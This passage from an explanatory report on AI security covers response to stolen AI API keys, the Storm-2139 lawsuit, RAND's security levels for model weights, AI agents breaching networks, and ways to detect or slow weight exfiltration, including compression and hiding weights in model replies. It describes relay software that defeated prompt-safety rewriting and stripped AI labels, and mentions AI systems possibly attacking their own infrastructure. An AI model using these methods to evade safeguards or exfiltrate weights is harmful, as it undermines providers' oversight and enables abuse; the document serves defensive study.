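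Outsiders cannot yet judge this trade-off well from what AI companies disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed reports on selected influence operations, and Google and Wiz describe selected thefts. These case studies cover what investigators found, but not how many innocent accounts they examined. If companies also published figures for false alarms and successful appeals, outsiders could replace the invented numbers in the base-rate example with real ones.

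## Revoking stolen access and suing the resellers

A company that finds a thief using its AI account will naturally cut off access at once, which stops the charges. But if the thief may be an influence operator, investigators also need to know what the thief wrote and where it went. Published advice on responding is based on cases of theft for resale, not influence operations. The lawsuit against the reseller Storm-2139 likewise concerns customers who made sexual and other abusive images, not political propaganda.

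### The order of response

1. *Preserve the logs.* Copy the usage, login and billing records to storage that the hijacked account cannot reach, and ask the provider to keep the prompts and outputs.
2. *Revoke the credential and everything derived from it*, including open sessions, temporary credentials, and any keys or accounts that the thief created.
3. *Find out how it leaked*, or the replacement may leak the same way.
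4. *Separate the thief's requests from the owner's.*
5. *Warn the platforms where the output appeared.*
6. *Settle who pays.*

Some advisers, including Heaton (2026) in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, tell businesses to revoke and replace an exposed key first, then check the account for unexpected use. The better order depends on how fast the thief is spending. Jet Night's supplier ran up about $125,000 an hour, so ten minutes spent copying logs would have cost about $21,000. At that rate, one person should disable the key while another saves the records. An operator who spends $22.50 a day on posts would cost the victim about 16 cents in the same ten minutes. That victim can save the evidence before revoking the key, unless the credential also opens customer files or other secrets.

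Revoking a key does not normally erase the record of its past use. Evidence disappears when an administrator also deletes the associated user, project or computer, or when the thief notices the revocation and wipes the logs through another login. Prompts can also expire. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company's Azure OpenAI service, which runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. It stored none for customers who were allowed to switch off abuse monitoring and did so.

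Revoking only one of several credentials can leave the thief with access to an account that everyone believes is clean. Heaton reports that one attacker in Google's cases disguised a backdoor account as an internal billing tool. UNC6993 generated extra keys in its victims' projects. If a victim revokes only the original key, the suspicious traffic may stop for a few hours, and the investigation may end before the thief resumes with a second key. Changing a password may also leave existing sessions open. The responder should therefore list everything created or changed since the earliest possible date of the theft and disable all the suspect items together.

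The list may have to include secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Heaton describes a case from Microsoft in which an attacker's AI agent took five minutes to go from searching for a secret to copying data out of the victim's key store. After a break-in like that, the victim has to replace every secret in the store.

Fixing a leak does not revoke keys that were already copied. On 18 November 2026, Microsoft identified a flaw in Azure API Management, a service that handles keys and traffic for customers' programs, and fixed it the next day. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Azure Flaw Exposed Customers' API Secrets*, reports that keys copied before the fix still worked until their owners changed them. A week without misuse also does not show that a leaked key is safe. When researchers at Stony Brook University planted working OpenAI keys in public software packages, the keys sat unused for weeks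 before somebody spent the whole balance in under 24 hours.

An investigator can use the signals of account takeover to separate the thief's requests from the owner's, sorting them by network address, program and time of day. Some requests won't clearly belong to either, and these should be kept separate. The owner's prompts may contain business secrets that no outside investigator needs to see, while the thief's requests are the basis for any refund claim. If the thief ran a relay, the investigator must sort the thief's requests again by language, subject and invented author, because one customer's propaganda may be mixed with many other customers' code.

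### Sharing findings with platforms and other providers

The provider is usually better placed than the account's owner to warn social media platforms, because it may hold the outputs and has contacts at those platforms. A platform can search for the generated text or images, the names of invented authors, and any usernames or links in the prompts. The warning should say that the account was hijacked and leave out the owner's own prompts.

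Other AI providers need different information, mainly the relay's network addresses, the reseller's aliases and the traits of its software. Microsoft found signs that the group it sued was also using other companies' AI services, in some cases with what appeared to be stolen Google credentials. If one provider acts alone, a reseller like this can move its customers to another provider's models.

Phishing cases offer a precedent for such cooperation. In 2024 Microsoft and NGO-ISAC, through which non-profit organisations share security warnings, obtained a court order against Star Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, records that the two seized 66 web domains while the US Department of Justice helped to disable more than 100 sites. No equivalent case involving a hijacked AI account seems to be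 public. Platforms can also pass leads to AI companies, as Meta did with its tip about the Godsin articles.

### The Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' API keys for Azure OpenAI to make prohibited images. The keys had been stolen, some from companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft calls the group responsible Storm-2139. In its amended complaint, Microsoft says it does not know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. In its February 2025 post, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the company says that members collected exposed credentials from public sources.

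The group used two pieces of software. One gave customers a simple form for describing the image they wanted. The other relayed the description to Azure with a stolen key and returned the result. The software also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts for safety, and told customers when a filter had rejected one. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

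Microsoft divides the group into three tiers. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images. Microsoft says the abuse would have continued beyond September 2024 if the company had not invalidated and replaced the stolen credentials.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024. It argued that the court had jurisdiction partly because the organisations that manage .org and .net web addresses are based in Virginia and because the relay copied images to a computer there. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

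On 27 February Microsoft named four people, alleging that Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong was a creator and that Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam were providers. Microsoft had also identified a person in Illinois but dropped its claims against them without naming them, to avoid complicating any criminal proceedings.

The amended complaint makes seven claims. The last column below is an assessment of whether each could also apply to an influence operator who used the same relay to write text.

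| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Fit with a text-only operator |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorised access to Microsoft's computers | Good, if the operator knew the access was unauthorised |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (circumvention) | Use of stolen keys to get around controls on copyrighted software | Possible |
| The same act (trafficking) | Supply of tools made for that purpose | Reseller only |
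| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Harmful images with Microsoft's trademark in their hidden data | Poor |
| RICO, on racketeering | A joint enterprise that committed repeated fraud | Mainly the reseller |
| Trespass to chattels | Interference with Microsoft's computers | Good |
| Tortious interference | Damage to Microsoft's contracts with its customers | Possible, if the operator knew of the contracts |

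Under each of the copyright act claims, Microsoft seeks either its actual damages or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations. For 2,500 violations, the second option comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

There appears to be no public report of a judgment, settlement or arrest in the case. The case title on Law360's page now includes "Does 4-10", as the amended complaint does, which suggests that the court accepted that version. The page lists no news after January 2025, but it has no story about the amended complaint either, so it is a poor guide to later events. Microsoft's own list is better evidence because other entries recorded arrests and prison sentences, while in mid-2026 the entry on Storm-2139 still mentioned only the court order and the disruption.

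### What the case shows about influence operations

The Storm-2139 case shows that resellers can use a relay to sell access across borders to people with little technical skill. According to Microsoft, one of the providers lived in Iran, and users lived in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Nobody has produced evidence that Storm-2139's customers made political propaganda.

The group's software could also have helped a propagandist make political images. Azure labeled each image as AI-generated, and the software could replace the label with its own data. Azure also rewrote prompts, partly to reduce the risk of deceptive pictures of political candidates, and the software tried to prevent this rewriting.

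Three of the users Microsoft sued had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules. A filter for abusive images would not have exposed them, nor would it be likely to expose an influence operator who translates articles or polishes reports. Microsoft could still sue the three over unauthorised access, and a provider that catches an influence operator using stolen credentials could do the same without having to prove that the operator's output was propaganda.

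### What a civil suit can do abroad

Foreign defendants often ignore American civil suits. Microsoft sued Fancy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, which US intelligence agencies have accused of interfering in the 2016 elections. According to SC Magazine's *Judge rules Fancy Bear APT must forfeit malicious domains to Microsoft*, nobody came to court to defend the group, so Microsoft won by default and took over the group's domains. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft another default judgment in a case against a North Korean group. A court can also order a defendant to stop, but a state's hackers have little reason to obey.

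Even defendants who respond may gain little. In a Google suit over a network of infected computers, two named defendants persuaded the judge to lift an early default, arguing in part that the court had no jurisdiction over them. SDNY Blog reports that the judge later entered a default judgment against them.

These suits work mainly through companies the court can reach. A company that manages web addresses can hand over a domain, and a hosting company can disconnect a server, even if the defendant never replies. In some cases the court appoints a monitor, which lets Microsoft act quickly against replacement sites. In a case filed in December 2021 against a Chinese hacking group, the monitor served until June 2025. Microsoft does not mention a monitor in its entry on Storm-2139.

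Seizing a domain cuts customers off from a relay but does not necessarily give investigators the relay's records, which could matter more than the domain. Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139's relay logged its customers' prompts, so investigators might be able to use a similar service's logs to identify which customer had been writing propaganda.

### How quickly resellers return

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly sellers of AI access recover from a seizure, but other illegal markets can return fast. German authorities shut down Crimenetwork in December 2024, and prosecutors allege that a new operator rebuilt it within days. Police did not arrest the suspect until 2026, according to ImmuniWeb's *Twins convicted in plot to destroy 96 US government databases*.

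A relay needs a server, a way to reach customers and a supply of keys. Heaton reports that Amazon saw criminals' AI agents use stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, so a reseller may be able to replace lost keys cheaply. Operation Bizarre Bazaar began about a year after Microsoft filed its suit, and Jet Night was in business in 2026. There is no evidence that either involved the same people as Storm-2139, but the lawsuit did not end the trade. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the lawsuit "a positive move" in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (2026), but he was unsure that it would matter in the end.

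For an influence operator, the loss of one relay may mean only a few days' delay and a new seller.

### What criminal law adds

A criminal case can lead to arrest, prison and a search of the suspect's devices, none of which Microsoft can obtain by suing. Connor Moucka, a Canadian, used stolen credentials to take data from customers of the cloud company Snowflake. Police arrested him in October 2024, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in August 2026 to charges that included conspiring to hack and extort more than 165 organisations. He faced a mandatory minimum sentence. An LLMjacking case might bring lighter penalties, because Moucka's crimes involved data theft and extortion.

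Prosecution takes time and depends on the country where the suspect lives. Police in Nigeria made arrests about three months after Microsoft acted against the phishing service RaccoonO365. In another phishing case, an Egyptian court sentenced members of a group to two to three years in prison, about 15 months after Microsoft's action. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer Storm-2139 to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. An operator who works for the Russian or Iranian government and stays in that country faces much less risk of arrest, although an indictment may make foreign travel risky.

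Victims are also unlikely to recover all their losses through a conviction. Moucka made at least $495,000, while the companies lost more than $9.5 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Canadian man pleads guilty hacking US cloud storage provider*. Recovering $495,000 from him would cover only about 5% of those losses.

### Who pays for the thief's use

The customer often starts in a weak position. Under the Microsoft customer agreement quoted in the complaint, the customer controls its end users' access and "is responsible for any use of the Products that does not comply". A customer could argue that this sentence is about end users and does not cover a thief. But Microsoft could cite the words "any use", and the customer may itself have leaked the key.

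In its lawsuit, Microsoft says the defendants drained customers' balances, and it also counts the value of the stolen services among its own losses. It does not mention refunds. Google's report on LLMjacking likewise gives the charges that thieves ran up, which may be more than the victims ended up paying.

A customer who wants a refund should report the theft quickly and provide the separated logs, the time when access was revoked and details of any spending cap that failed. Whether the provider must reduce the bill depends on the contract and local law. US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but that rule does not cover charges that a thief runs up with a company's API key.

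Providers have less financial reason to stop suspicious use if customers always pay for it. But if the provider always pays, customers have less reason to protect their keys, and some may falsely blame a thief for their own spending. A fairer contract would make the customer pay up to its spending cap and the provider pay for any use beyond the cap or after the customer has reported the theft. A customer with a $5,000 cap would then owe $5,000 even if a slow cut-off let the charges reach $26,000.

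Billing disputes could also help expose influence operations. Before a support team refunds a small unexplained charge and closes the case, it should ask the provider's abuse investigators to check what the thief was doing, while the prompts still exist.

### Public naming or quiet disruption

The strongest evidence for public naming is how Storm-2139 reacted. After the filings became public, members speculated about one another's identities, and Microsoft's lawyers received emails from suspected members who blamed others. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users. Such tips can give investigators new leads, though the senders had reasons to mislead. Publicity may also scare off a relay's customers by showing them that its owner can be sued and its records exposed. Microsoft called the deterrent effect powerful, but based that claim on the group's alarm rather than on a measured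 fall in theft.

Publicity can endanger the people who bring the case. Members of the group posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, sometimes including photographs. In an earlier Microsoft suit over the Waledac network of infected computers, the defendants tried to knock the law firm's systems offline, according to Silicon UK. A company may also name the wrong person, and a later correction may not repair the harm. Naming a suspect too early can also interfere with a criminal case, which is why Microsoft withheld the names of two people in the United States.

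Quiet disruption gives investigators time to match a stolen account's output to public posts, find the operator's other accounts and arrange for several companies to act at once. But the propaganda and the usage charges continue while they watch. A provider could easily cover charges of $22.50 a day and keep watching for a week with the owner's consent, but it should cut off the thief immediately if the charges are $125,000 an hour.

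The best response to an influence operation is probably to investigate quietly for a short time, remove the accounts all at once and then publish a report of the findings. The public needs to know which articles and personas were fake, even if nobody can name the people behind them. The report should also disclose that the operator used stolen access, but identify the victim only if the victim agrees.

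## Securing model weights against intruders and insiders

A provider cannot recall a stolen copy of a model or cut off the thief's access, as it could with a stolen account. The thief escapes the provider's logs, filters and bans and can train away the model's refusals. Open-weight models offer the same freedom, so stealing a model gives an influence operation an advantage only in tasks the stolen model does better.

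The evidence on weight theft comes from leaks, break-ins and tests of hacking skill. None of it involves an influence operation.

### What the thief still needs

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights. One is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which is a small amount of information that many employees know and that a thief might be able to infer from the weights. The other is computing power, which RAND estimated to cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so generating 10,000 posts a day of 150 tokens each would cost less than $7.50 a day.

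A price per token is misleading for a propagandist, though, because it applies only if the machines stay busy. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and each AI chip holds 80 gigabytes. The operator needs at least 13 chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. At $3 an hour each, the 16 chips would cost $1,152 a day. An operator who writes the day's posts in a single batch could rent them for one hour for $48, still about twice the $22.50 for the hosted model in the earlier example. An operator whose fake personas hold live conversations would have to keep the chips running.

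The operator also needs engineers, who may have to adapt free model-serving software to the stolen model's proprietary design. If the operator rents the chips, a hosting company again has a customer record and may be able to see the traffic. The stolen copy gets no updates, while the developer keeps releasing better models.

Some influence operators could run stolen weights. CopyCop has run Llama 3 on its own servers, and a well-funded commercial firm could hire the staff to run a larger model. State agencies may have suitable machines. So more operators could probably run stolen weights than could steal them. An intelligence service might give an operator the weights, or a criminal might sell them.

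### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. RAND included a method if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

| Group | Routes | Example |
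|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the developer has not patched |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | A hidden backdoor in the login system |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software that the developer uses |
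| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, or signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in the office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, blackmailing or placing an employee |

Strong defences against one group do not make up for weak defences against another. A developer can guard its main store of weights perfectly and still lose them if a researcher has left a copy on an ordinary server. An attack may also start far from the weights. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years.

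The experts then scored each route from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. If a route scored above 1 for a class, RAND added measures against it to the security level meant to stop that class. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company that considers only criminals may overlook them.

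These scores are informed opinion. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about state attackers. They also agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
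| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, insiders, industrial spies | Few people with access, an interface that makes copying difficult, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff |
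| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervision of everyone with access, very few trusted suppliers |

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data even while a processor is working on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but thought it was not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

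An attacker also has to get through two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The extra layers allow for flaws the defender doesn't know about. At SL3, a developer has to assume that an attacker may already be inside or may hold a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor has not yet discovered or fixed. At SL4, it has to assume that the attacker holds many zero-days.

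An SL5 attacker may have up to 1,000 specialists, several years and a budget of $1 billion for one operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. One difficulty is that customers use hosted models over the internet, so a developer cannot just disconnect the servers that run them. Attackers can also steal weights through those servers, a route that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail.

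### Matching operators to levels

RAND classifies attackers by their resources, so the same kind of organisation can fall into different classes. A commercial propaganda firm with a few technically minded employees would probably make an amateur or opportunistic attempt, which SL2 should stop. If it hired experienced hackers or bribed an engineer at the AI company, the developer would need SL3.

Defending against a criminal group also requires SL3. Such a group would more likely want the weights for sale or extortion than for propaganda, but it could sell them to an influence operator.

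Protecting a model from a state intelligence service requires SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly the service wants the model. The leading services can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, while SL5 is meant for the handful they prioritize most. Propaganda alone probably wouldn't justify one of that handful, because a better model seems to be worth little to propagandists. Stealing a model that can break into foreign networks might well justify one. Even a developer worried about influence operations therefore has to base its security level on the model's most valuable use.

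### Insiders

Employees with access to the weights can steal them without breaking in. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, which is not designed to stop them. The human intelligence routes RAND lists include bribery, extortion, and getting an agent hired. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and its measures also hinder an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop.

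The number of people with access matters a great deal. If each has an independent chance *q* of betraying the company in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each person with access independently had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% with 1,000 people and 3% with 30. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Requiring two people to approve each access also helps, because a single corrupt employee must then recruit or deceive another.

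In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. A hidden recorder is better suited to stealing ideas than to stealing terabytes of model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the methods behind a model. Those methods could help a rival developer or a state build its own model, but would be of little use to someone who only wants to write posts.

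Developers may also have to treat their own AI agents as possible insiders. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which security projects would give the most benefit for their cost. The fifth-ranked project was studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on.

### Leaks and break-ins so far

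RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The first was LLaMA, whose weights Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said in early 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

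In both cases, people who had received the weights legitimately passed them on, so better protection against intruders at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented the leaks. A developer that lets another organisation hold its weights also depends on that organisation's staff and security.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder stealing a leading developer's proprietary weights. The first Fireworks breach came fairly close because it affected some customers' incomplete models, but public accounts of it do not mention the weights of any leading proprietary model.

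*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered those systems in under 12 hours through third-party software. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

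If Anthropic's account is right, the company kept its weights separate from its office systems, as it should. The intrusion was still a possible first step towards the weights. Salary records show who might be open to a bribe, and internal messages show who works on what and how colleagues write to one another.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Running stolen weights also adds no charges to the victim's bill, unlike using a stolen API key. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and giving the model to a careless propaganda contractor would risk exposing the theft.

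### What developers have promised

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated policies on how they will protect more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). RAND had complained a year earlier that such policies called for security in proportion to a model's risk but gave no concrete plans.

The 2025 policies of three leading developers described their security goals in different ways:

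- Anthropic named attackers. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard aimed at sophisticated attackers other than states. The standard required two people to authorise access to weights. It did not cover states that specifically target the company, or sophisticated insiders. That is roughly SL3 with a gap for the most dangerous employees.
- Google DeepMind used RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommended a level for each dangerous capability, up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research.
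- OpenAI tied its safeguards to what a model can do. Its Preparedness Framework required them before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development for one with "Critical" capability.

Google DeepMind's approach is the easiest for an outsider to compare with RAND's list. OpenAI's has since become the most urgent, because in November 2026 the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability as Critical. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

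These promises are difficult to verify. In its 2026 study, RAND writes only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the practices required at the lower levels. Audits of AI companies' security ranked seventh in importance in the survey by Gekker and colleagues. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such services. But customers and governments need some evidence beyond a developer's own word.

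### Cheap automated intrusion

RAND defined its levels when a skilled intrusion needed skilled people. A test published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026 casts doubt on whether this is still true. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

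| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Claude Mythos Preview had only in April become the first AI model to beat the institute's simulation of a small and weakly defended network.

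The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate was 39% on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any challenges in the top category. But OpenAI says Astra found and used two zero-days during one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

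Cheap intrusion weakens assumptions behind RAND's levels. RAND scores the chance that a single operation succeeds, and warns that the overall risk is higher if many attackers try. Suppose one automated attempt costs $168 and has a 1% chance of success. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would cost $33,600 and have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, because early failures may alert the defenders and copies of the same model may all miss the same flaw. Even so, an attack that is unlikely to work on any one attempt may be worth repeating at this price.

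The other assumption is that only states have large stocks of zero-days. If a criminal group can use an AI model to find them, its software attacks may come to resemble those SL4 is meant to stop. The group would still lack a state's ability to tap cables, place agents or get equipment makers to cooperate. RAND's measures are therefore still useful, but the attackers listed beside each level are out of date, at least for software. A developer that chose SL3 to keep out criminals should probably adopt SL4's software measures sooner, such as reducing the number of programs that can reach the weights and having people check those that remain.

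Few criminals can yet use a model like Astra without its safeguards, because these still apply to a hijacked account. Open-weight models have no provider to filter requests, but according to AISI, they trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the best models' more recent jumps in capability. If they do, developers have only months to prepare.

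*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen an increase in these attacks since September, which it linked partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The trade in stolen credentials may therefore be helping people who break into networks, perhaps including those of AI developers. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. After the Zero Energy test, it advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026). RAND recommends much the same for SL3, with a main focus on reducing the number of things an attacker can target.

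To steal a model, an intruder who controls a company's network, as Astra did in the test, still has to reach the weights and then move a very large file out without being stopped. At SL4, the weights are kept in isolated storage.

### The cost to research

Strict security slows AI research. At SL4 and above, researchers cannot bring their own devices near the weights or install software freely, and at SL5 engineers may have to leave a broken service offline because connecting a repair tool would be too risky. RAND's experts argued most about measures like these, which reduce productivity and make collaboration harder. A developer that adopts them may fall behind rivals that do not, and some experts thought SL3 was enough against any attacker. Others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, in which case the measures would slow the developer's research without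 doing much to stop those states.

RAND answers the complaint about productivity by arguing that most people who work with a model do not need to be able to copy its weights. A researcher can send the model prompts, fine-tune it or measure its behaviour through a restricted interface, while the weights stay on a machine that few people can access. This argument is convincing for routine work, but less so for researchers who study the weights themselves or for an engineer who must quickly find out why a training run failed. They would need exceptions, which the developer would have to monitor closely.

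Commercial pressure is harder to overcome, because a company gains little from defending its models against states if its competitors' models remain easy to steal. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can handle the threat from states, and their experts ranked a national strategy to deter such theft as the most important project. Governments could also pay for protection that companies can't justify commercially. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running models under very tight restrictions, but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

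## Slowing and detecting the removal of weights

An intruder who reaches a model's weights still has to copy them out, and the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte or more. The text that customers receive is much smaller. A 150-token social media post takes up about 600 bytes, so 10,000 of them come to about 6 megabytes. A developer can therefore limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights and still serve its customers. An intruder could still steal the weights under such a limit, but copying them would take longer, which gives the developer more time to detect the theft.

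The evidence on these defences comes from calculations and laboratory tests, not from real thefts, and none of it concerns influence operations.

### How long a theft takes

Let *S* be the size of the weights, *c* the factor by which the thief can compress them, and *r* the rate at which data can leave unnoticed. The theft then takes

*T* = *S*/(*c* × *r*).

For weights of one terabyte:

| Rate at which data can leave unnoticed | Uncompressed | Compressed tenfold |
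|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 1 day |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 100 days |

A long delay is useful even if nobody notices the theft, because the model becomes outdated before the thief has all of it. A propagandist who needed 1,000 days to steal a model would probably end up with a worse one than the open-weight models available by then.

A limit on outbound data is useful because it does not depend on guessing the thief's method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network. But the limit has to cover the whole data centre. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an intruder who controls 10,000 servers could have each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights and finish before anyone could step in.

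The limit also has to leave room for busy days. Suppose a provider normally sends out 400 gigabytes a day and sets its limit at 500. An intruder can use the spare 100 gigabytes a day to finish stealing the weights in 10 days. If the provider compresses its outgoing text to a quarter of its size, it can cut the limit to 125 gigabytes. That leaves 25 gigabytes spare, so the theft takes 40 days. Compression helps the defender because text generally shrinks more easily than weights. *Haiku to Opus* also suggests a stricter design in which the strongest model only gives very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply.

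Anthropic has put limits on outbound data, which its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls. To set them up, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intrusions. The company expected to tighten the limits until even an intruder who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

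### How far a thief can compress the weights

AI companies already compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work well immediately. A thief can accept more damage from compression and repair the model with further training after the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed two open-weight Qwen models, in which each weight normally takes up 16 bits, then retrained them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

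| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression, which slightly overstates it. The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at that level. The retraining that repaired it used just a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount in its original training. A model that started from random weights scored 25.6 after the same retraining, about what guessing would achieve, so the ability must have survived in the compressed weights.

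The larger model lost much more, but it got only a twentieth as much retraining, so the two results are hard to compare. The paper also suggests that 160-fold compression may be possible for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. That figure is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested whether the compressed model still worked.

For an influence operator, even a modest loss of quality could wipe out whatever advantage the stolen model had over an open-weight one.

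### The chance of getting away with it

Brown and colleagues also estimate how likely a theft is to succeed. They imagine an intruder who controls the servers that run a model about the size of GPT-4, with 3.6 terabytes of weights. The intruder hides the weights in replies to 200,000 fake accounts, and a tenth of each reply carries hidden data. If the defender has a probability *p* of noticing on any given day, the theft succeeds with probability

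(1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

They set *p* at 0.1% and assume 32-fold compression, which they call extreme. With their inputs, the formulas give these results:

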